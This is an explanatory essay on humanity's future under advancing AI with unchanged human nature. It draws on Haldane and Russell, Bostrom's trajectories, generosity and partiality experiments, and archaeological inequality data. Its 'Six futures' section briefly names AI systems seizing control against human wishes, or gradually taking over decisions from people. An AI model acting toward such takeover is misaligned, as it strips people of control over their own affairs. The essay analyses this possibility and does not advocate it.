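# What Could Become of Humanity if AI Keeps Advancing and Human Nature Does Not Change

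## The question and the futures compared

Theologians have long considered the long-term future of humanity, and philosophers and economists now study it too. One question is what would become of people if artificial intelligence (AI) kept gaining abilities while human nature stayed fixed. A fixed human nature here means that nobody alters people genetically, surgically, digitally or by treatments that improve their morals, so present human motives, abilities and lifespans persist.

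The first condition, that AI keeps advancing, extends a trend already under way. The second International AI Safety Report, the work of over 100 independent experts from more than 30 countries, concluded in early 2026 that the capabilities of general-purpose AI had developed rapidly over the previous year, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. The trend could stop, so its continuation is an assumption here rather than a forecast.

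Continued growth could lead to full automation, in which machines can do nearly all paid work as well as people and more cheaply. It could also lead to superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at practically every cognitive task. Nick Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, counts strategic thinking, scientific analysis and technological creativity among those tasks. Either state could come without the other. Cheap machines of ordinary human ability would be enough to automate the economy, while a superintelligence without good robots would leave plumbers and nurses in work for a time. Alignment is separate from both. An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues the aims its makers intended it to have. An aligned system need not be benevolent, because its makers could intend it to serve a dictator's aims.

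### Fixed motives and fixed abilities

The second condition, that human nature does not change, covers both motives and abilities. Motives shape what people do with AI. If they stay the same, people will bring to AI the self-interest, partiality towards family and group, and desire for rank that they bring to everything else. Many experiments have measured how strong each of these motives is. Abilities affect whether people can compete with AI. If they stay the same, people will still think at the speed of neurons, forget much of what they learn, and die after about eighty years. A surgeon needs well over a decade of training and then works for perhaps thirty years, whereas copying a trained program takes minutes.

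Arguments about hoarding, oppression and war depend mostly on human motives staying the same, while arguments about unemployment and loss of control to AI depend mostly on human abilities staying the same. If people became saints but kept their present abilities, machines would still underbid them for nearly every job and might still escape their control, but the machines' owners would share what the machines produced. If people kept their present motives but somehow acquired abilities to match the machines, they would keep their wages and probably their say in government, but they would go on fighting each other over territory and status, with better weapons. So evidence that one is fixed does little to support arguments that depend on the other being fixed.

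The condition excludes enhancement, which means using technology to change human abilities or motives, including by merging with machines. It also excludes uploading, which Bostrom describes as scanning a brain in fine detail, reconstructing from the scan the network of neurons that did the thinking, and running that network on a computer, where the mind can be copied and sped up like other software. Slowing ageing is excluded too. Bostrom estimates that a person who kept the death rate of a twenty-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average, and such a person would save, plan and rule very differently from anyone now alive. Schooling, laws, ordinary medicine and tools that people can pick up and put down are still allowed. The boundary is somewhat blurred, because life expectancy has perhaps tripled since the Pleistocene without any deliberate change to human biology.

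An obvious objection is that technology will change human nature whether anyone plans it or not. Sotala's 2012 essay *Technology will destroy human nature* makes this objection by analogy with a 1967 experiment. The biologist Sol Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with the raw materials it needed to copy itself, moved some of the copies to a fresh dish, and repeated the procedure. The RNA no longer needed to make a protein coat or infect a host, and the strands that copied themselves fastest crowded out the rest. After 74 generations, the sequence had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. Sotala thinks human beings keep their familiar character because of similar constraints. They cannot rewrite their desires, merge their minds or copy their best workers. Once technology loosens those constraints, Sotala argues, some people will drop whatever has become a burden, and those who don't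 follow will be outcompeted by those who do. Bostrom had proposed controlling such evolution through a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, but Sotala expects all such efforts to fail.

This is a strong argument about what happens eventually, but it gives no date. The RNA experiment cannot supply one, because it shows how selection works on molecules that only replicate, not how quickly people would start altering themselves or how many governments would forbid it. Without technology, human biology changes slowly. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, cite archaeological evidence that human cognitive abilities have been similar for roughly 250,000 to 300,000 years, although they expect genetic drift to turn our descendants into another species eventually. It therefore matters which technology arrives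 first. If AI passes human ability before anyone can do much to improve human beings, unaltered people will make the decisive choices, including who gets enhanced and for what purpose. Sotala's own list of constraints also includes the present inability to build superintelligent AI, and removing that constraint would endanger humanity even if people had not changed. Asking what happens if human nature stays the same also provides the baseline needed to judge what enhancement would add or prevent.

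### Haldane and Russell

People were arguing about this a century ago. In February 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane read a paper to the Heretics, a Cambridge society, and it was later published as a short book, *Daedalus or Science and the Future* (Haldane, 1924). The book discusses the novelist Samuel Butler's vision of humans dwindling into parasites of machinery until the machines finally replace them as masters of the planet. Haldane thought it unlikely that anyone would stop research before that point, because capitalism protects scientists for the profits their work brings, and competing nations will hardly give up the advantages of science. He also thought human nature could change. He imagined children grown outside the womb from a few selected parents, and breeding that might one day change human character as quickly as people now change their institutions.

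Haldane was still hopeful, for a reason unrelated to breeding. He argued that applied science tends to magnify injustices until nobody can bear them, and that the average man, whom no prophet or poet could move, then puts an end to them. His example was the war of 1914–18, which was so destructive that governments set up the League of Nations. He allowed that it might take another world war or two to convince the majority, and he called the prospect hopeful only if mankind could adjust its morality to its powers.

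The philosopher Bertrand Russell replied with *Icarus or The Future of Science* (1924), named after Daedalus's son, who flew too near the sun. Russell feared that science would serve the power of dominant groups instead of making people happy. For most of the essay he took human passions as they are and considered only how science helps people gratify them. Dogs overeat when they can because they inherited a fierce appetite from wolves, which need it because food is scarce. Russell thought that rivalry and the love of power had become dangerous in the same way, since industry had removed the old limits on indulging them. He pointed out that two rival oil companies would make more money if they combined, but their directors prefer to compete because they want to win. The extra output of the industrial age had gone first into a larger population, then into comfort, and then into war.

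Russell also considered altering the passions by injection, based on a theory of glands then in fashion. He predicted that rulers would use the method to make people obedient. A secret society of physiologists could inject the world's leaders with benevolence, but the physiologists would want to do so only if they were already benevolent. This is a good reason not to treat enhancement as a solution to the problems that fixed motives create.

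The two men differ most on whether ordinary people keep the means to resist. Haldane's mechanism works only if the average man can act once he has had enough. Russell described a world in which one group wins a struggle for mastery of the planet and crushes the first half-dozen revolts, after which the defeated give up hope. He expected such rulers to grow lazy and milder once they felt secure, and thought that a fuller democracy might even follow. Neither man had much evidence beyond the war they had just lived through. The League, on which Haldane relied, failed to prevent a second war, and no group has ever ruled the whole planet, so nobody has seen whether its rule would soften. Their disagreement matters for AI because governments have needed the labour and military service of their populations, which has given ordinary people power over them. Machines that could work and fight would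 weaken that power.

### Six futures

If AI keeps advancing and human nature does not change, six outcomes cover most of what writers on the subject expect, although published lists divide the possibilities differently.

- Human work keeps its value. Most people go on earning a living by paid work, because there remain enough tasks that machines do worse, or that customers want a person to do.
- Concentrated ownership. A small group owns most of the machines and land and so receives most income, while courts and elections may carry on as before.
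- Permanent minority rule. A small group holds political power by force, and nobody can remove it.
- Shared abundance. People who no longer need to work receive a large and secure part of what machines produce.
- AI in control. AI systems make the decisions that matter, either because they seized control against human wishes or because people handed over one role after another until little was left to them.
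- Destruction by human use of AI. People kill most or all of humanity, or wreck civilisation, with weapons or other means that AI gave them. The machines do as their users tell them.

The last two futures differ in alignment, which has failed if AI systems take control against human wishes but may have succeeded perfectly if people use obedient machines to fight a war.

Some of these futures can exist together. A few families might own nearly everything while taxes or their generosity leave everyone else richer than today's middle class, which would combine concentrated ownership with shared abundance. Well-disposed AI systems might also run the world and feed everyone. Permanent minority rule and AI in control exclude each other because only one party can have the final say, but a ruling group that leaves more and more decisions to its AI systems could pass from the first to the second without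 noticing when it happened.

One future can also lead to another. The first is closest to present conditions, and full automation would end it for most people. Owners who receive most of the income can then buy or capture the state, so concentrated ownership may become minority rule. Rulers who already control the state can likewise seize the property. Shared abundance can turn into concentrated ownership or minority rule if those who live on their share lose the power to insist on it. Destruction can follow any future in which people still command the machines. If it falls short of extinction, human work may become very valuable again.

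Because these futures can overlap or follow one another, the chances that each will occur at some time can add up to more than 100 per cent. They must add up to 100 only if one fixes a date, adds a category for anything left over, and assigns every mixed case to a single category. Baum and colleagues sort the future of civilisation into continuation of the status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and expansion into space. They accept a similar overlap, since a technological breakthrough might lead to catastrophe or to expansion into space.

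### Likelihood, value and duration

How likely a future is, how good it is and how long it lasts are three different things, and writers on the subject often substitute one for another. Bostrom charts humanity's possible paths with technological development on the vertical axis, and warns that "up" does not mean "better". Russell treated survival and value almost as separate questions. He named worldwide domination by one group as the only solid hope for civilisation, then wondered whether collapse might be preferable. Judgements of value also depend on whose welfare counts and how. Baum and colleagues discuss ethical theories based on the average person's welfare and others based on that of the worst off. These could rank concentrated ownership very differently, since a handful of enormous fortunes raises the average without helping the worst off.

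Judging duration requires some idea of what "long run" means. Bostrom distinguishes four patterns. In extinction, the human species ends, either by dying out or by turning into something else. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers, without ever dying out or rising far above its present level. In a plateau, development levels off near the present state or somewhat higher. The fourth pattern is posthumanity, a misleading name because Bostrom's definition does not require any change to human nature. A population above a trillion, an average life of more than 500 years, the near-disappearance of psychological suffering, or any other change as large as these would qualify. If human nature stays fixed, people cannot live that long, but they could still live on the output of superintelligent machines, and that world would arguably be posthuman in Bostrom's sense.

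Bostrom suggests that a few hundred or a few thousand years might be enough for any of the four futures to play out. That span also suits a question about fixed human nature, because it is long enough for institutions to settle after advanced AI arrives and too short for genetic drift to produce a new species. The distant future is not always harder to foresee than the near one. Bostrom compares it to a journey: we may not know where a traveller will be after one hour, but still know that she will have arrived after five.

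Bostrom observes that recurrent collapse becomes less likely the longer the period considered, since each cycle carries some chance of ending the pattern for good. If that chance is *p* in every cycle, the probability that the pattern survives *n* cycles is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 per cent, the pattern has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 cycles and a less than 1 per cent chance of surviving 500. The pattern can go on for ever only if *p* shrinks towards zero fast enough.

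The same arithmetic applies to a regime. A government with a 1 per cent chance of falling in any year has about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would have to cut the yearly risk to about 0.07 per cent. Permanent minority rule would therefore require a very low risk of collapse, which fixed lifespans make harder to achieve because every ruler dies and each succession gives rivals an opening. Bostrom suggests that a plateau might last if a very stable political system, with greatly increased powers of surveillance and population control, chose to preserve the status quo. If such a tyranny were horrible enough and nobody could ever overthrow it, he would class it as an existential disaster alongside extinction, even though the human species survived.

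## Which human traits matter and how firmly they are established

Four human traits largely determine whether the owners of the machines would share their income and whether a ruling group could keep its power: generosity towards strangers, partiality towards one's own group, concern with rank, and the urge to dominate together with the dislike of being dominated. The evidence is uneven. Economists have tested generosity in hundreds of experiments with real money, while most knowledge of dominance in small societies comes from anthropologists' descriptions.

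### Generosity towards strangers

The simplest test of generosity is the dictator game. An experimenter gives one player some money and lets her hand any part of it, or none, to a stranger who has no say. A purely selfish player would keep everything. In 2011, the economist Christoph Engel pooled the results of more than a hundred papers and found that players gave away about 28 per cent on average. Just over a third gave nothing, about one in six split the money equally, and about one in twenty gave it all away.

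The average is well established, but it depends on how the game is set up. According to FORRT's *Dictator games*, a record of attempts to reproduce Engel's study, a 2014 reanalysis by Zhang and Ortmann confirmed the result with one important exception: people give less if the rules also let them take money from the other player. Giving also falls by about half when not even the experimenter can tell who gave what. *Taking games* (Flage, 2025) combined 39 experiments in which dictators took money from the recipient instead of giving it. They left the recipient about 35.5 per cent of the money, compared with 27.5 per cent in the ordinary game. People apparently share more when the money seems to belong to someone else already. Owners who regard the output of their machines as their own property would be in the position of dictators in the ordinary game, who share less.

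In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, report that university students offer 40 to 45 per cent on average, and that responders refuse offers of 20 per cent about half the time. In the dictator game, where the second player cannot refuse, students usually give 20 to 30 per cent on average, and the most common gift is zero. Much of what looks like generosity in the ultimatum game therefore depends on the second player's power to refuse.

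Students are an unusual sample of humanity, so Henrich and colleagues took the ultimatum game to 15 small societies of foragers, slash-and-burn gardeners, herders and farmers. The 564 pairs each played once, anonymously, usually for at least a day's wages. If everyone cared only about money, responders would accept any positive offer and proposers would offer the least they could. Minimal offers were not common in any of the societies. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the stake, among the Quichua of Ecuador and the Machiguenga of Peru, to 57 per cent in the Indonesian whaling village of Lamalera.

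Responders varied just as much. The Tsimane of Bolivia accepted all 70 offers, although nearly half were for 30 per cent or less. The Hadza of Tanzania refused 43 per cent of offers of 20 per cent or less, and the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea even refused some of more than half. For each group that refused any offers, the researchers estimated which offer would have earned a proposer the most. In all of these groups, the average offer was higher than that, although fear of refusal could explain part of the difference.

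Age, sex and wealth did not consistently predict how an individual played. The society mattered more, with higher offers where people traded more in markets and gained more from cooperating in daily life. Fifteen societies are too few to establish a cause. But if working together does teach people to be fair to strangers, machines that took over the work might make people less fair without changing human nature.

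### Partiality towards one's own group

People treat some strangers and acquaintances differently from others. Economists call someone a universalist if she gives a stranger's welfare the same weight as that of a person close to her. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) measured this in 63,788 people from 60 countries, mostly by telephone. Each respondent imagined dividing $1,000, adjusted for local incomes, between two other people with the same standard of living. Some questions paired a random stranger from the respondent's country with a relative, friend, neighbour, or person of the respondent's religion or ethnic group. Another paired a compatriot with someone from anywhere in the world.

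On average, respondents gave the closer person about 63 per cent. About 27 per cent split the money equally, while 6 per cent always gave everything to the closer person. Cappelen and colleagues interpret these shares with a simple model, in which *a* is the weight a respondent puts on the closer person's welfare and *b* is the weight she puts on the stranger's. If the benefit of money grows with its logarithm, she will give the closer person the share *a*/(*a* + *b*). A share of 63 per cent then implies that *a* is about 1.7 times *b*, so the stranger counts for nearly three-fifths as much as the friend or cousin. This bias is milder than talk of tribal human nature suggests. However, respondents could not keep any of the money, so the ratio does not measure how they would weigh a stranger against themselves.

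Many people also think it is right to favor those closer to them. Cappelen and colleagues asked half the sample what they would do and the other half what would be morally right, and the share for the closer person differed by only 0.6 percentage points. An owner who left a vast fortune to her children might therefore believe she was doing the right thing.

The strength of the bias varies by country, although country explained only 8.4 per cent of the variation between individuals. The average share for the more distant person ranged from about 26 per cent in China, India and Israel to 46 per cent in Ethiopia. Universalism was lower where kinship ties were tight and higher in democracies. To test whether democracy might be a cause, the researchers compared age groups who had lived under it for different lengths of time, and migrants to the same country from more and less democratic homelands.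 In both comparisons, people with more experience of democracy were more universalist. This result is fragile because it is statistically significant only after correcting answers that respondents or interviewers seem to have reversed by mistake. If it holds, a dictatorship that lasted for generations could narrow people's sympathies and so make itself harder to overthrow.

### Concern with rank

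Some people would rather be poorer than earn less than others. Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, asked students and staff at a Harvard school to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year and others would earn $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and others $200,000. About half chose the first world, even though it would give them half the purchasing power.

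Respondents cared most about relative standing when the choice involved attractiveness or intelligence, and least when it involved holiday time. A later survey by Solnick and Hemenway, *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?* (2005), again found large differences, with health and safety among the things people judged least by comparison. Age, sex and income made no significant difference. But *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, quotes another survey in which women cared more about relative income than men did. All these choices were hypothetical, and a second survey by the same two researchers is a weaker check than a replication by somebody else. It seems safe to conclude that many people care about rank, but not that the figure of one half is a constant of human nature.

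A positional good is something people value for being better than what others have, such as the top rank in a profession or the best house on the bay. More production could not put everybody in the top tenth, so competition for rank would outlast scarcity of food, housing and medicine. On this evidence, most people would welcome good health regardless of how healthy others were, and machines could provide it to everybody.

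Concern with rank can also make people unwilling to share, even when they would lose little by it. Solnick told Harvard Magazine that people prefer to keep school funding in their own districts because educating other people's children helps their own children's competitors. A very rich owner could give away most of her fortune without losing any comfort, but she would fall behind owners who gave less. The same concern can also encourage giving, as when donors compete to put their names on hospitals. The effect depends on what their peers admire.

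### Dominance and resistance to it

Chimpanzees and gorillas have marked hierarchies, and so do human kingdoms and states, but many nomadic foragers have no one who can give orders. Drawing on a survey of many cultures, Boehm (1993) argues in *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy* that foragers also have the urge to dominate, but deliberately keep each other equal because followers who dislike being bossed around combine to dominate their leaders. A summary of his theory by Southern Illinois University Edwardsville describes the underlying disposition as a desire to dominate if possible but, above all, to avoid being dominated.

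Others noticed such behaviour before Boehm. P2P Foundation's *Intentional Levelling To Maintain Socio-Political Equality* reproduces his account of earlier fieldwork, including Richard Lee's observation that !Kung followers in southern Africa strongly tended to restrict the rise of any one man, including leaders. The methods become harsher as the offence gets worse. *Protecting the tribe from dominant leaders* lists criticism, ridicule, disobedience, desertion, removal and assassination.

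Other researchers have qualified the theory. Cheng points out in *Dominance, prestige, and leveling* that even the most egalitarian foragers differ in rank, because they defer to people whom they think successful. They are equal in the sense that their leaders, or "Big Men", cannot force anyone to obey and have influence only as long as they attract followers. David Erdal and Andrew Whiten replied to Boehm in 1994 that equality could come from many individuals each resisting domination, without the group acting as a ruling body. A ruler could prevent resistance that requires a coalition by stopping people from conferring, but scattered individual defiance would be harder to stop.

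These bands also may not represent the whole human past, because anthropologists observed them in recent times, often on land that states did not want. But they do show that people with the same motives as everyone else can keep would-be rulers in check for long periods.

### Does human nature make oligarchy inevitable?

People do not always end up under the rule of a few. They have lived in forager bands without rulers, in chiefdoms, in empires, and under elected governments that voters regularly remove. Human biology has changed far too little to explain these differences, so something other than human nature must determine which human motives prevail.

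Bargaining power explains much of this. In a nomadic band, a bully must sleep among people who are as well armed as he is, and his followers can leave. Nobody can store much food, so nobody can feed a private army or starve opponents into obedience. In an empire, a ruler can tax stored grain, pay soldiers with it and punish rebels one village at a time. The ruler may be no more ambitious, and his subjects no less resentful, than they would be in a band, but the subjects find it much harder to act on their resentment. The ultimatum and dictator games show the same effect on a small scale. Human nature is the same in both games, but the division changes when one player loses the power to veto it.

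Institutions determine which motives are rewarded. Elections let people act on their dislike of domination without killing anyone, and independent courts make it less risky for officials to refuse orders. Institutions also have to be maintained. In public goods games, players choose how much of their money to put into a common fund, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally among them. Henrich and colleagues note that students contribute 40 to 60 per cent in a single round, but contributions fall towards zero when the same people play repeatedly, so initial goodwill is not enough to keep such an arrangement going.

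A more cautious version of the claim, that a few people will tend to rule wherever the rest cannot resist, is consistent with Boehm's foragers, who could resist. Their example does not prove that millions of people could restrain a ruler as a band of thirty can. Boehm saw a "potentially explosive political tension" in any reverse dominance hierarchy, according to P2P Foundation's *Reverse Dominance Hierarchy and State Formation*, and thought it important for explaining how central power first arose. Predictions of oligarchy under advanced AI therefore have to rest on how AI would affect ordinary people's bargaining power, not on greed or ambition alone, since both were present in the egalitarian cases too.

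### Wealth, power and generosity

Those predictions also depend on whether people become meaner as they grow richer or more powerful. Paul Piff and colleagues made a well-known case that they do. The researchers reported in *Having Less, Giving More* (2010) that people of lower social class were more generous in a dictator game, and in a 2012 paper that drivers of expensive cars in California cut off pedestrians and other drivers more often.

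Later tests have not supported the general claim. Stamos and colleagues (2020) repeated part of the 2010 work in two preregistered studies and did not find the effect. Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle (2015) found in large representative surveys that people of higher class were more likely to give to charity and gave a larger share of their income. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop (2021) deliberately misdelivered letters to rich and poor Dutch households, and the rich households were substantially more likely to return them. In the data of Cappelen and colleagues, people in the top 40 per cent of incomes were slightly less universalist than their compatriots, but the difference was smaller than that between men and women, which was about two percentage points. On the whole, there is little reason to think that ordinary differences in wealth make people much more or much less generous.

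Evidence on the very rich is scarcer. Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy (2015) ran games with people who had at least a million euros in the bank. These millionaires gave more to poor recipients than players had in any previous study, and they gave more when the recipient could not refuse the offer than when he could. Students show the reverse pattern. This suggests that some rich people treat giving as charity when the recipient is powerless and as negotiation when he can refuse.

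None of these experiments puts people in a position like that of someone who owns a large part of the world. Henrich and colleagues note that raising the stakes in the ultimatum game to three months' income hardly changes the results, but players can lose that much and still keep their place in society. A millionaire who gives away a hundred euros is still rich and safe, whereas an owner who gave away half the world's machines would give other people the means to outvote, outbid or perhaps imprison her. Laboratory games measure how much money people will give up to be kind or fair, not how much security, and fear might keep even a generous owner from sharing control.

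Averages are also a poor guide when very few people decide. If one player picked at random from Engel's experiments owned everything, there would be a 36 per cent chance that she would give nothing. If five such players owned everything and chose independently, the chance that all of them would give nothing would be about 0.6 per cent (0.36⁵). Actual owners would not be a random sample, because they would have won a long competition for wealth or power, which may favour people who want rank and control more than most. They would also influence one another's choices.

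## Who gained from farming and the early state

Evidence about what large owners do has to come from history, and farming provides the longest record. Human nature has stayed much the same over the roughly twelve thousand years since people first began to farm. Farming arose independently in several parts of the world, and the same land could eventually feed many times more people than hunting and gathering had.

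### What house sizes reveal

Archaeologists estimate inequality among early farmers from the sizes of their houses, because these farmers left no written records of their wealth. They measure the floor areas of houses that people in one settlement used at about the same time, then calculate a Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all have the same) to 1 (one has everything). A Gini of 0.25 means that two houses picked at random differ, on average, by half the mean house size.

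Measuring inequality by house size probably understates it. *Changes in agglomeration and productivity are poor predictors of inequality* compares ancient houses with modern property data and concludes that differences in floor area are proportional to income inequality but underestimate wealth inequality. Each Gini coefficient also covers only one settlement, so a village of identical huts scores close to zero even if everyone in it pays rent to a lord in a distant city.

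In 2017 the archaeologist Timothy Kohler and his team compared houses at 63 sites in Europe, Asia, and North and Central America, according to Cosmos' *The wealth of Neolithic nations*. The median Gini was 0.17 for hunter-gatherers, 0.27 for small-scale farmers and 0.35 for larger-scale farming societies. Inequality later rose higher in Eurasia than in the Americas. The team attributed this to Eurasia having more large animals that could be domesticated, which let farmers cultivate more land and later let mounted warriors conquer larger territories.

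A much bigger dataset shows that the increase was slow. Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025), in *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, analysed 47,019 houses at 1,173 sites and dated each site by the number of years since farming had become common nearby. The mean Gini was 0.22 at sites without farming. It was 0.25 in the first 1,500 years of farming, 0.33 in the next 1,500, 0.34 in the 1,500 after that, and 0.37 at later sites. Some of this rise may come from changes in the sample, since the latest group includes no sites from the Americas. Nearly all of the rise occurred in settlements that belonged to a hierarchy of villages, towns and cities. Independent villages stayed near 0.25 for thousands of years after they took up farming.

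Farming did not always lead to high inequality. The Greek towns of Halieis and Olynthos had Gini coefficients of 0.10 and 0.18 in the fourth century BC, about six thousand years after farming became common in the region. *Five thousand years of inequality in the Carpathian Basin* reports an average Gini of 0.209 and no significant rise over the whole period, although its data have a gap between 3800 and about 2000 BC.

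Inequality sometimes arose without farming, reaching 0.38 in some fishing and foraging settlements on the north-west coast of North America. *The economics of early inequality* (Dow and Reed, 2023) traces inequality to barriers between places. As populations grew and foragers settled down, those who held the richest sites could keep outsiders away by force, and this began before agriculture.

In *100 generations of wealth equality after the Neolithic transitions*, Kerig, Crema and colleagues (2025) found no marked rise in inequality during the first 2,000 years of farming. They suggest that people may have used their higher productivity to work less instead of producing more. Leaders may also have given their surplus away. In recent New Guinea societies, "Big-men" controlled more pigs and shell valuables than their neighbours but won prestige by handing them on, so their houses were not much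 larger.

### Why ploughs and grain favoured elites

Inequality depended partly on what limited production. A family that farms with hoes has little use for more land than its members can work, and a neighbour without land can usually clear some. The family needs labour more than land, but it cannot easily accumulate labour or leave it to its children unless it can force other people to work.

With a team of oxen, one farmer can plough far more ground, so extra land becomes worth having. Once farmers have taken the good land, those with more of it produce more. They can pass their fields and oxen to their heirs, so an advantage in one generation carries over to the next. Families without enough land have to work for those who have it, particularly at harvest, when even a farmer with oxen needs many workers. In Bronze Age Mesopotamia, elite households lent oxen to sharecroppers.

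Bogaard, Cruz and colleagues (2025), in *Labor, land, and the global dynamics of economic inequality*, tested this account by classifying sites according to whether labour or land was scarcer. The average Gini was 0.239 at the 734 sites where labour was scarcer and 0.394 at the 442 where land was scarcer. In Europe the averages were 0.237 and 0.349, and in Asia 0.247 and 0.417. South America had a wider gap, 0.239 against 0.488, although its farmers had no plough animals. Large terraces and irrigation works there made land more productive and worth controlling, as oxen did elsewhere.

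Kerig and colleagues found no clear link between animal traction and unequal houses in the first two millennia of farming, and a few of their results pointed towards greater equality. They argue that while land was still plentiful, farms tended to be the same size because each had one ox team. Kohler, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Wealth inequality in the prehispanic northern US Southwest*, found that inequality among the Pueblo people, who had no oxen, was higher when less unoccupied farmland remained, which also suggests that land scarcity mattered more than oxen. If a few owners came to control the land, energy and computing equipment that AI needs, they would have an advantage similar to that of people who owned scarce farmland, but cheap machines that anyone could run might not create one.

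Government also made a difference. Teotihuacan in Mexico and Mohenjo-daro in the Indus valley were large cities where land was scarce, yet their houses were fairly equal. Bogaard and colleagues associate both with collective government, in which no single ruler held all the power. This evidence is weaker than the house measurements, because it is a correlation and archaeologists have to infer the cities' politics from ruins. But it suggests that scarce land did not force people to accept extreme inequality.

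States can take a surplus too, by taxing it, and some crops are much easier to tax than others. Farmers must harvest wheat or barley within a short season and store it until the next harvest, so a tax collector knows when to come and where to look. The collector can carry away the grain, which keeps for years and can feed soldiers. But cassava can stay in the ground until the family wants to eat it. It is heavy and rots soon after harvest, so an official who seized it could do little with it.

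Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2022), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that this difference, not the size of the harvest, explains where states arose. They used soil and climate to estimate how much more food cereals could yield than roots and tubers in each place, rather than comparing the crops people actually grew, because rulers might have made their subjects grow grain. A larger advantage for cereals predicted more hierarchy, but more productive land in general did not. Mayshar told the University of Warwick that highly productive roots and tubers were a "curse of plenty" because they prevented states from emerging, though these crops may equally have protected farmers from tax collectors.

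The Inca ate a great deal of potato, but their empire still fits the theory linking early states to cereals if what matters is how easily officials can seize and store a crop, not whether it is a cereal. The Inca also grew maize, and they freeze-dried potatoes into *chuño*, which keeps for years. By the same reasoning, AI's output could be very easy to tax if it came from a few large data centres that cannot move, though rulers need not spend the revenue on the poor.

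### How much an elite can take

A poor society cannot be extremely unequal for long, because most of its income has to be spent on keeping people alive. *Pre-Industrial Inequality* (Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson, 2011) turns this observation into a formula for the highest Gini coefficient a society can sustain, called the inequality possibility frontier.

Suppose a society has *N* people, a mean income *m* and a subsistence income *s*. An elite that makes up a fraction *e* of the population takes everything above subsistence. The other (1 − *e*)*N* people receive *s* each, so the mean income of the elite is

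*h* = [*m* − *s*(1 − *e*)] / *e*.

With two classes, and no inequality within either, the Gini is the income gap between them, multiplied by each class's share of the population and divided by the mean income:

*G* = *e*(1 − *e*)(*h* − *s*) / *m*.

The gap *h* − *s* equals (*m* − *s*)/*e*. Substituting this and writing *a* for *m*/*s*, the number of times mean income exceeds subsistence, gives

*G* = (1 − *e*)(1 − 1/*a*).

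If the elite is tiny, *e* is close to zero and the highest possible Gini is about 1 − 1/*a*. That limit is 0.5 when mean income is twice subsistence (*a* = 2) and 0.9 when it is ten times subsistence (*a* = 10). Growth therefore allows much greater inequality but does not make it inevitable.

Milanovic and colleagues estimated incomes in 28 societies, from the Roman Empire in AD 14 to British India in 1947, to see how close real elites came to the limit. Most of their estimates rely on "social tables", lists of classes with the size and average income of each. The best known is Gregory King's table for England and Wales in 1688, which has 31 classes, from vagrants and cottagers to lords. Mean incomes in these societies were only about 1.5 to 6.8 times subsistence, thousands of years after farming began.

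On average, inequality reached 77 per cent of the possible maximum. The lowest figure was 48 per cent, in Java in 1924. Four societies were at or above 100 per cent: Moghul India in 1750, New Spain around 1790, the Maghreb in 1880 and Kenya in 1927. A figure above 100 per cent may come from errors in the data, or it may mean that some people were living below subsistence, which is possible only for a time. The percentages depend on an assumed subsistence income of 300 dollars a year at 1990 prices, but most of the gain above bare survival in these societies still went to a small part of the population.

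Their average Gini was 0.46, compared with 0.41 in the modern countries in roughly the same territories. The modern countries are much richer, so their elites could take a larger share of income, but inequality there is only 44 per cent of the maximum the formula allows. Even Brazil and South Africa, among the most unequal countries, reach only a little over 60 per cent.

The formula also assumes that everyone receives enough to live on. Historical elites had a selfish reason to leave people that much, since a landlord whose peasants starved would lose his income. An owner whose machines did all the work would not have this reason, because he would not need other people's labour. He might still feed everyone out of kindness or fear, which would cost him a small part of his income if *a* were very large.

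### When plague made labour scarce

The Black Death made labour scarce and land plentiful, the reverse of the usual situation. Between 1347 and 1351 it killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people but left the farmland intact. Landlords in western Europe then had to compete for tenants and workers. England's government tried to hold wages at their old level with the Statute of Labourers of 1351, but by the middle of the fifteenth century a labourer's daily wage bought roughly twice as much as before the plague, and serfdom there gradually disappeared. The economic historian Guido Alfani has used tax registers to show that the richest tenth in north-western Italy also lost part of their share of wealth.

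Scarce labour did not help workers everywhere. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, lords in Prussia, Poland and Bohemia restricted peasants' right to leave and demanded more unpaid work. A Polish law of 1520 set a minimum of one day a week, and many lords later required several. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that free land, free peasants and a class of landowners who do not work cannot all exist together. When land is plentiful and workers are scarce, peasants can ask for more or leave to farm for themselves, so landowners can live off them only by taking away their freedom.

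Historians still disagree about why the two halves of Europe diverged. Robert Brenner argued in 1976 that western peasants had stronger village organisations for resisting their lords. Others stress the profits that eastern lords could make by exporting grain. Serfdom in the east tightened over several generations, so the plague cannot be its only cause. Being economically valuable was clearly not enough to protect people who could not leave or resist.

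### Does large-scale levelling require violence?

In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel treats the Black Death as part of a wider pattern. He argues that large reductions in inequality have come mainly from four kinds of disaster: wars that mobilised whole populations, violent revolutions, the collapse of states, and deadly epidemics. He finds that peaceful reforms rarely achieved as much.

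Some archaeological evidence supports his view. According to *The roots of inequality* (2017), Kohler found four periods of rising inequality among the ancient Pueblo people, and each ended in violence and greater equality. The last coincided with the complete depopulation of the Mesa Verde area. Kohler warned that high inequality in the United States might likewise lead to revolution or collapse. But extreme inequality does not reliably bring about its own end. *Housing inequality and settlement persistence are associated across the archaeological record* found that longer-lived settlements tended to be slightly more unequal, and that inequality did not predict when people would abandon a settlement.

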